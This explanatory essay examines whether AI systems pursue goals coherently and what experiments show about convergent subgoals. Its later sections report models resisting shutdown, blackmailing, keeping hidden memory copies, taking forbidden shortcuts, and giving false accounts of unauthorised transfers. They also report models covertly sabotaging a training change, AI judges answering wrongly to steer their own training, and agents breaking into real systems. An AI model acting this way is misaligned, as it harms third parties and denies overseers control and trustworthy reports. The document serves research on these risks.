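Nearly all of these predictions assume that an agent pursues its goals consistently. Tarsney's random agent, for example, always maximises expected utility on one fixed scale. An AI whose goal changed from nails in the morning to screws in the afternoon, or that lost track of its plan after an hour, might never gain much power. Some writers argue that capable AIs will be consistent because inconsistency puts an agent at a disadvantage. Experiments on language models since 2025 have produced mixed evidence.

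### The money pump

Suppose the nail factory's AI has a steel contract and can pay to exchange it for another. It compares contracts on price, quality and delivery speed, and prefers one contract to another if it is better on at least two of these.

| Contract | Price | Quality | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Middle | Worst |
| B | Worst | Best | Middle |
| C | Middle | Worst | Best |

Suppose an AI prefers contract B to A for its quality and speed, C to B for its price and speed, and A to C for its price and quality. Each preference is sensible, but together they form a circle. If the AI starts with A and will pay $100 for each improvement, a trader can sell it B, then C, then A again. The AI then has its original contract and $300 less, and after 100 rounds it has lost $30,000.

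Philosophers call this a *money pump*. The *coherence argument* uses it to predict how advanced AIs will behave:

1. Unless an agent acts as if it were maximising expected utility, someone could offer it a series of choices that would leave it worse off by its own standards.
2. Advanced AIs will not make such choices.
3. So advanced AIs will act as if they were maximising expected utility.

Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* asks why an AI would care that expected utility is popular with academics. According to the coherence argument, an AI has its own reason to follow expected utility, because it will lose things it wants if it doesn't.

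### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

The link between consistency and expected utility comes from a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It sets four conditions on an agent's preferences between lotteries of the kind Tarsney uses:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
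- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z at the same odds.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some gamble between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other gamble between X and Z.

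An agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent likes X at least as much as Y exactly when

Σ P_X(o) × u(o) ≥ Σ P_Y(o) × u(o)

where the sums cover all outcomes o, and P_X(o) is the probability of o under X.

We can work out the AI's utilities from its choices. Suppose it prefers 3 million nails to 2 million, and 2 million to none. We can set the utility of 3 million at 1 and of none at 0. If the AI is indifferent between 2 million for certain and a 70% chance of 3 million (otherwise none), the utility of 2 million is 0.7. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale, so doubling every utility or adding 5 to each would not change any choice.

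The AI's preferences among the steel contracts violate transitivity, so no utility function fits them. But the theorem includes nothing about money pumps. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that none of the theorems people cite for the first premise states it. Defenders need separate arguments that violating each condition would leave an agent worse off, and those arguments rest on assumptions that could be false.

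The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) offers such arguments for the first three conditions, but finds no equally compelling one for continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a dollar to avoid a one-in-ten risk of disaster, and also a dollar to avoid a one-in-a-trillion risk. This may be unwise, but it isn't a guaranteed loss, because the agent gets a little more safety for its dollar.

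### Gaps in an agent's preferences

Thornley's main objection is to completeness. An agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album might not prefer either. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. If they still have no preference after the dollar is added, they have what Thornley calls a *preferential gap*, and no utility function can represent their preferences.

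A trader might try to exploit such a gap. Suppose the factory's AI has a gap between a new furnace and a longer lease on the building. It trades the furnace for the lease, then trades the lease and $100 to get the furnace back. Neither trade goes against its preferences, but it ends up $100 worse off than when it started.

The AI can avoid this by never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. After turning down the furnace, it will refuse the furnace minus $100 and keep the lease. Thornley proves that this rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three conditions assume completeness, so a gap in an agent's preferences weakens the case for those conditions too.

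If an agent has no preference between two things and considers each trade separately, it won't object to an exchange, so a trader can always move it in the most profitable direction. This is a common reply, but it doesn't apply to an agent that remembers what it has turned down. A better reply is that the rule makes the agent behave more like a maximiser as it makes more choices. After taking the lease, the AI acts as if it preferred the lease to the furnace minus $100. But it settles only the gaps in its preferences that it meets, and may settle them arbitrarily, so nobody could have predicted its later choices from a fixed ranking at the start.

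### Does every behaviour maximise something?

AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argues that even a perfectly consistent agent might not pursue goals in any worrying sense. As *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises his argument, any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising a utility function doesn't make an agent goal-directed.

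A creature that only twitches on the ground maximises a function that gives 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to everything else. The factory's AI might likewise have wanted to own each steel contract for a while. A traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then to fly home has not fallen for a money pump.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that the preferences an agent actually has are what matter, not the ones an observer could invent for it. Grace imagines an AI assistant that agrees to a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then saves $1 by accepting evenings only. Its user now pays $6 a week for a membership that offers no more than the $5 one did. An observer could explain this by supposing that the assistant enjoys negotiating. But if the assistant actually wants its user to have money and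 a good membership, it has a reason to weigh them more consistently. Its developers have a similar reason to fix it, and a less wasteful rival might replace it.

Grace expects such corrections to make an AI better at pursuing roughly the goals it already had, and very rarely to turn it into something like the twitching creature. But nobody knows how strong this pressure is, and humans still make inconsistent choices after hundreds of thousands of years.

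Training gives another reason to expect goal-directed AI. Developers usually reward results, and an AI that kept exchanging contracts in a circle would earn less reward. This is probably the best practical reply to Shah, but it depends on how developers train AIs, and the theorem adds little to it.

### Does inconsistency cost anything?

The philosopher Adam Bales doubts the second premise, that advanced AIs will avoid such losses. A money pump harms an AI only if someone knows about its circular preferences, wants to exploit them and has the right goods to trade. People are more likely to exploit others by lying or using economic power, and consistent preferences don't protect against either. Company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce the same kind of circle as the steel contracts, yet companies survive in competitive markets. Removing every inconsistency would also take effort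 and computing power that an AI could use for something else.

However, circular preferences can waste resources even without a trader to exploit them. Omohundro describes a driver who wastes fuel by repeatedly moving between three cities. Grace describes a company that rotates through three chief executives with different priorities and keeps undoing its own work. Bales's objection is therefore strongest for inconsistencies that an AI would rarely encounter. Bales accepts that development will probably push AIs towards approximate consistency, especially in common situations and where exploitation is a real danger.

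*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) stresses that a language model's architecture doesn't guarantee consistent preferences, so researchers have to test how consistent its preferences are. Consistency requires, for example, that changing an option's label doesn't change how likely the model is to choose it.

### The "hot mess" experiments

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by behaving inconsistently. They gave models the same tasks many times and split the average error into two parts:

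error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one. Variance is how much its answers differ between attempts. They defined incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance:

incoherence = variance / error

Suppose two models each write a program that has to pass five tests, and each fails a fifth of the tests on average. One fails the same test on every attempt, while the other fails each test on a random fifth of its attempts. Counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0 gives:

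| Pattern of failure | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same test every time | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Each test one time in five | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.8 |

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its objectives. Each model usually attempted each task at least 30 times.

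In every setting, errors became less consistent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were less consistent.

Giving the models a larger budget for reasoning made them more accurate and, except for Sonnet 4, slightly more consistent. Averaging several attempts also improved consistency, because it divides the variance by the number of attempts and leaves the bias unchanged. With a bias² of 0.04 and a variance of 0.16, averaging four attempts would reduce the variance to 0.04 and the incoherence to 0.5. But an AI acting in the world often can't undo its first attempt and try again.

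Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In another experiment, small networks were trained to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned the right target sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

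Hägele and colleagues also report an earlier survey in which five people ranked 60 AI models, humans, other organisms and organisations by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent, but this is weak evidence because there were so few judges.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the determined pursuit of a goal the AI wasn't trained to have. For example, an AI might intend to run a nuclear power plant but get distracted by French poetry. They don't expect this to protect people from badly chosen training goals. As models improve, random errors could shrink until most of the remaining error comes from the goal the developers chose.

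### What the incoherence measure misses

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), the blogger RobertM objects that this measure has little to do with whether an AI's goals are coherent. Measured incoherence can rise as a model improves. If the second programming model failed each test on only 1% of its attempts, its incoherence would increase from 0.8 to 0.99. A rock, which always does the same thing, would be perfectly coherent by this measure. One of the paper's authors agreed that the word was confusing and suggested the more exact "cross-sample error-consistency". The revised paper uses "error-incoherence".

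Another commenter on the post points out that behaving randomly is sometimes the best strategy. A perfect player of rock-paper-scissors chooses at random, so the measure would count the player's losses as incoherent. RobertM also notes that an AI could hide its real aims while researchers tested it, so its errors in the tests might be ordinary, inconsistent mistakes.

Task difficulty may explain part of the main finding. One commenter argues that models make more random mistakes on harder tasks, so variance will account for a larger share of the error. This doesn't necessarily follow. If the second programming model failed each test half the time, its incoherence would fall from 0.8 to 0.5. But difficulty could increase variance's share if models usually get easy questions wrong because of a fixed misconception, and hard ones wrong because they waver between several answers.

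Comparing attempts at the same question controls for difficulty, but not for how many answers the question allows at each length of argument. A short argument may be able to support only one answer, while longer arguments can support several. Longer reasoning would then come with more varied answers because of the question, even if the model kept working on the same task throughout.

A defender of the study replies that a very capable AI with the wrong goal should fail consistently, as the CoinRun agent did when it kept running past the coin, so inconsistent failures are some evidence against that kind of misalignment. This is reasonable, but the evidence is weak because the tasks mostly had known right answers and gave the models little opportunity to pursue a goal of their own, and because the models date from 2025.

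### Do preferences become more consistent?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, measured consistency in a different way and found that it increased with scale. They drew pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked 23 language models which they preferred. They asked each question several times and in both orders, then gave each outcome a mean utility μ and a spread σ to fit the formula

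P(model chooses x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. If both spreads are 1 and x has a mean utility 1 higher than y, the model should choose x about 76% of the time.

The formula described larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes formed a circle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Choosing by coin toss would produce a circle in a quarter of sets. Larger models also valued gambles closer to their expected utility. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

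Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life. Larger models were more opposed to future changes in their values, as the argument for goal preservation predicts, but they were also generally more opposed to AIs gaining power by force. Researchers got these results by asking the models to choose between outcomes, so the results don't show what the models would do to bring those outcomes about.

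Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such preferences motivate models to work harder. They again found consistent preferences in seven newer models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices not used to fit them. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. The instructions named something a sponsor would fund if the work won, and other models judged the work without knowing what that was.

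When models worked for an outcome they ranked high, the result beat their work for an outcome they ranked low 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. They could have done better, because an appeal to try hard produced the better work in 76.8% of comparisons. When winning would fund something harmful, their work beat work with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time.

Working no better for a preferred cause doesn't by itself show that a model's preference is unreal. A conscientious translator wouldn't translate better for a favourite charity either, but would already be trying hard, and the effect of the appeal suggests that the models weren't. The results for harmful causes show that consequences can affect a model's work, perhaps because developers had trained the models against those causes. Zhou and Ackerman also cite work by Slama and colleagues (2026) in which models' preferences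 matched their donation advice and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Preferences may therefore guide a model's direct choices between outcomes more than its effort on other tasks.

These results don't contradict the hot mess experiments. A model can rank 500 outcomes consistently and still go off course during a long task. To be the maximiser the convergence arguments describe, it would also have to act on that ranking over many steps.

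### What partly consistent systems would still pursue

The weakest form of instrumental convergence doesn't depend on consistency. Money, time and computing power are useful for most goals, even if a particular agent uses them badly.

An agent doesn't need a lifelong goal to pursue such things either. It only has to be consistent until its task is done, like the AI that makes one cup of coffee.

Even an AI whose goals keep changing might gather resources. If the factory's AI wants nails on Monday and screws on Tuesday, it has a reason to buy steel on both days. It will waste some of that steel if it melts down Monday's nails to make Tuesday's screws, but it could still accumulate a lot. Goal preservation is different, because an AI whose goals keep changing is evidently failing to protect them.

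Seizing power from people would usually require an AI to stay consistent for much longer. Suppose a takeover needs 1,000 steps and the AI has a 1% chance of permanently losing track of the plan at each step. It will complete the plan about once in 23,000 attempts. If the chance falls to 0.1%, it will succeed more than a third of the time. An AI that can notice its own mistakes, or work with other AIs that check for them, could succeed more often in both cases.

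Inconsistency is therefore unreliable protection against a takeover. Companies want AIs that can complete long projects, so they have a strong commercial reason to remove the inconsistency. A very capable AI also might not need to be especially consistent to take over. One commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* suggests that a nematode worm may be more coherent than a human, yet an early orca civilisation would be much safer living next to the worm than next to the human.

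## What AI systems show about convergent subgoals

Even an AI that pursues its goals inconsistently could resist shutdown or take someone else's resources. Researchers have looked for such behaviour in current language models, but one striking case proves little. Suppose the nail factory's AI takes steel from another company. This supports instrumental convergence only if AIs with very different assignments also take resources, and if the AI was neither told to take the steel nor playing a rogue machine from fiction. It should also leave the steel alone when more steel wouldn't help it make nails, because an AI that took it anyway would have some other motive.

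### Blackmail and shutdown in 2025

In 2025, Anthropic put models from several developers to work in fictional companies and gave them a reason to act against their employer, such as a plan to replace them. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) recalls that some models blackmailed a user to avoid shutdown. Anthropic called this *agentic misalignment*. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints parts of Anthropic's original account. Models from every major developer in the study showed some willingness to do harm when something blocked their goals, including corporate espionage and, in extreme scenarios, actions that could lead to someone's death. Anthropic attributed this to deliberate reasoning rather than confusion, but knew of no such case outside experiments.

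Models from many developers did it, so the behaviour probably wasn't a quirk of one company's training. But the threat was part of the scenarios, and machines in fiction often scheme to avoid replacement, so the models may have been imitating those stories.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Anthropic has since reported much less misbehaviour in the blackmail scenario. But when researchers suppressed the internal activity representing test awareness in one Claude model, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. A model may therefore behave well on a well-known test partly because it recognises the test.

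Palisade Research, an AI safety group, tested shutdown more directly in 2025 by giving models a series of simple maths problems. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the models learned partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems, which some models often did.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then investigated the causes. Their analysis indicates that unclear instructions and sensitivity to wording explain much of the resistance, according to *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026). For example, a prompt may give a model problems to solve and warn it about shutdown without making clear which should take priority.

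This doesn't rule out instrumental reasoning. A model that stays on because it thinks it ought to finish the problems is treating survival as a means, as Omohundro predicted. But if it stops resisting as soon as someone makes clear that shutdown comes first, its developers can prevent the behaviour with one more sentence of instruction. The worrying case is a model that keeps resisting after it has been told this.

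*Revisiting the shutdown problem* separates three claims that people might draw from such results. The first is that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations. The second is that, without substantial intervention, some future systems will too. The third is that, without such intervention, some future systems will resist even when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. The experiments bear mainly on the first claim, and even for that claim, most of the results for twelve of the models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

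Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, criticise this whole line of research in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compare studies of scheming AIs with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers read human traits into the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing. Researchers can easily make the same mistakes when they read a transcript in which a model writes about saving itself. The criticism applies less to experiments that measure how often a behaviour occurs and compare that rate with a control condition, as more of the later work does.

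### Scoring replies

InstrumentalEval, a benchmark from 2025, replaces anecdotes with a score. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) describes how it works. The benchmark has 76 tasks in six groups, based on the classic lists of convergent subgoals. A second language model reads each reply and gives it a score between 0 and 1 for how far it pursues such a subgoal. Researchers then use 0.5 as the cut-off and calculate

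instrumental rate = replies that reach the cut-off / all replies

A model that gave 19 such replies across the 76 tasks would have a rate of 25%. Researchers can also use two judge models and report how often the judges agree.

Agreement between judges makes the labels more stable, but the labels can still be wrong because two judges can share a bias. The rate also doesn't explain why a model gave a particular reply. A model might describe how to gather resources because they would help with its task, or because the question resembled a story in its training data. To separate these explanations, researchers need to run the same task again, changed so that extra resources no longer help.

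### When a shortcut stops being useful

In an experiment, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues gave ten models office work on a computer, such as keeping an online service running when its budget was short. Each of the seven tasks had an official procedure and a shortcut. One shortcut was to take credits from another team without approval, and another was to override the controls that would shut down the model's machine. The instructions never suggested the shortcut, and a program checked afterwards whether the model had used it.

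The researchers ran every task in eight versions, three times per model, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. The rates implied by the published totals and differences vary a great deal between versions:

| Version of the tasks | Shortcuts in 210 runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 4 | 1.9% |
| Same, but with monitoring | 6 | 2.9% |
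| Same, but with vague rules | 14 | 6.7% |
| Same, but success is critical | 4 | 1.9% |
| Same, but success is critical and the stakes are existential | 3 | 1.4% |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

The models almost stopped taking the shortcut when it was no longer useful, as we would expect if they took it for instrumental reasons rather than out of a habit of grabbing resources. But the rules allowed the shortcut in both versions that test this, so the comparison shows only that models prefer useful options. The evidence that models break rules for instrumental reasons comes mostly from the last row, where only the shortcut would finish the job. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference, while blocking the official procedure made them take the shortcut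 nine times as often.

The records of the models' actions fit the same explanation. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues confirmed that 83 of the 86 cases were shortcuts taken to complete the task. In 74 of these the model tried the official procedure first, and in 69 it had opened a document that set out the rules. Faced with the same budget shortfall, one model moved another team's credits and wrote that finance would sort it out later, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Some models also gave false accounts afterwards, such as describing an unauthorised transfer as approved. The researchers found no coherent planning against the user.

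In a small follow-up, two of Google's Gemini models took the rule-breaking shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official procedure was blocked, but in 4 of 18 when they were given an approved way to report the problem. A reminder of the rules had the same effect.

Those two models also produced 57 of the 86 cases in the main experiment. GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced none in 168 runs each, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%. Omohundro expected such tendencies in any advanced system unless its designers counteracted them. The difference between the models is consistent with his view and suggests that developers can counteract these tendencies, at least in short tasks like these.

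Because each task had its own shortcut, the experiment doesn't show that many different final goals lead to the same subgoal. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues accept this, and add that a model may have suspected it was being tested without writing that down. They also cite Hopman and colleagues (2026), who found little scheming in realistic settings but large changes when short additions to the instructions encouraged the model to act independently.

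### Scenarios from the summer of 2026

Lynch and colleagues went looking for failures on purpose. They invented workplaces, had an AI auditor play the people in them, and adjusted the scenarios as they searched for serious misbehaviour. They then ran each of the main workplace scenarios 20 times per model, and another AI sorted the results. To show how much a rate might change with another 20 runs, they used the Wilson interval. If a model misbehaves in a share *p* of *n* runs, the interval runs between the two values of

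(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Three failures in 20 runs give an interval from 5% to 36%, and no failures still leave room for a true rate of 16%. The interval covers only the luck of the draw. It makes no allowance for a scenario that researchers refined against particular models, so the rates can't rank developers or predict how often ordinary users will see such behaviour.

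In one scenario, an AI agent works at a fictional laboratory that plans to remove a model's internal representations of introspection. The agent has objected that the model could then no longer withdraw its consent to training, and the project's leader has overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs (76% to 99%) and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one run it disabled the change, reported a routine success, and confessed only when the leader asked direct questions. Ten of the other eleven models never interfered secretly in a combined 200 runs, but each interfered openly in 2 to 13 of its 20 runs.

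In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote that it might be in a test. It interfered secretly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. This difference is too small to show whether suspecting a test affected its behaviour.

The agents' stated reason was concern for another model. An agent that wanted power to serve some unrelated goal would have had little reason to intervene, because intervening risked its own access and reputation. The behaviour looks more like that of a conscientious employee who goes too far, which fits the evidence that models take on characters from human text.

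Other scenarios produced a similar mixture of behaviour. When a company founder asked for help in hiding a suspicious payment to himself, GPT-5.5 altered the records in 13 of 20 runs. In another run it disobeyed him and warned the investors. Neither the harmful obedience nor the unauthorised moral action was an attempt to gain power. When a laboratory seemed to be publishing a misleading safety claim, a few models sent confidential information outside the company, but none did so in more than 3 of 20 runs.

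One transcript comes much closer to self-preservation, the first item on Bostrom's list. Gemini had instructions to accept shutdown gracefully, but it saved a public copy of its memory. When its operator told it to remove the copy, it secretly kept another. Still, this is a single case from a search for failures, with no estimate of how often such behaviour occurs, and its plot is familiar from science fiction. The warning from *Lessons from a Chimp* therefore fully applies to it.

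### Judges that protect their values

A more controlled experiment by Lynch and colleagues tested whether models act on the consequences of what they write. They asked models to judge 18 transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an order on moral grounds, for example to help with political surveillance. The judge had to say whether the model had followed the order, and the correct answer was always no. The researchers varied only what they told the judge about how the answer would be used:

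| Judge | "No" would train refusals away | No stated use | "Yes" would train against compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% wrong | 27.8% wrong | 16.7% wrong |

Claude Opus 4.8 showed a still sharper contrast, giving wrong answers 74.4% of the time in the first condition and 3.3% in the last. Each figure comes from 90 answers. The transcript stayed the same while the stated consequence changed, so the models were evidently using their answers to influence training. Some models gave wrong answers in up to 26.7% of cases even when they could decline to answer.

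This result is the closest of these to goal preservation. Some of Opus 4.8's private reasoning objected to training "future versions of me" to behave differently. Other reasoning was about any AI that might learn to obey harmful orders, which is a moral concern that doesn't require a wish to preserve oneself. Models from four other developers gave far fewer wrong answers, between 1% and 14%, but the researchers had chosen transcripts about issues that Claude models tend to care about. If goal preservation is convergent, the other models should protect their own values when those are at stake, but this experiment can't show whether they would.

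The result also creates a problem for the research, because many studies rely on AI judges, and a judge biased towards a misbehaving model could make that model look safer than it is. Even GPT-5.5, which sorted the results of the workplace scenarios, gave wrong answers 11% of the time in the first condition.

### Attacks on real systems

AI agents have also harmed people outside experiments. Lynch and colleagues describe one that published a personal attack on a software maintainer to pressure him into accepting code he had rejected. Other models have broken into real systems during security tests. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had reported that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

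Anthropic later found a fourth incident and examined all four in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In each case, a model had to retrieve a secret from a simulated target. It was told it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published harmful software, which outside systems installed. The model then entered a security company's database. In the process, it tried to get money for a phone number, which it needed to open an account. This is resource acquisition as Bostrom describes it, and nobody had told the model to do it. But Anthropic found no sign of any goal beyond the assigned exercise, so getting money seems to have been only a step towards finishing it.

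Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, despite plenty of evidence that they were real. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with clearer evidence, the model acknowledged more possible harm but kept attacking unless the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that it had no permission.

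Anthropic called the models reckless and their reasoning biased, but found no attempt to hide what they had done. In some cases the models tried to stop the task. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to find a way to quit. This behaviour might come from a strong push to complete the exercise, but is unlikely to come from a drive to keep running regardless of the goal.

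AISI also had an incident, in tests where it had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model tried to get harmful code into other people's software and used fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. AISI says this caused no real harm. Because the fake accounts were plainly deceptive, Anthropic's finding about concealment in the other four incidents shouldn't reassure anyone about this one.

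Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the AISI tests in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, if asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other developers' models gave similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues advise researchers to count bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model writes that nothing is real.

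That advice is compatible with *Lessons from a Chimp*, from the same institute, though the two seem to conflict. An attack on strangers is a failure whatever caused it, but the attack alone doesn't show that the model was trying to gain power.

### Low risk from limited ability

Training can reduce this kind of recklessness. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, and only after writing that their surroundings were simulated. This was correct, so the test can't show what they would do on a real network.

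Anthropic also searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incident of similar or greater severity. But most of those runs probably gave the model no opportunity to attack anyone, so we can't use the number to calculate how often models misbehave when they have the opportunity.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe, widespread misalignment that nobody had noticed. In October, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the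 report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was brief and relied on Anthropic's own account.

If METR is right about the reason, the scarcity of open power-seeking in 2026 is weaker evidence about future systems than it seems. The nail factory's AI would have the same record as an AI with no interest in power as long as its chance of a successful takeover stayed below its 1% threshold. Current models show little sign of weighing their chances in this way, and far more signs of pushing too hard at a task or defending a moral view. Thorstad's third claim, that agents would pursue such subgoals until humanity lost control, concerns systems that could succeed, and none of these experiments tested one.
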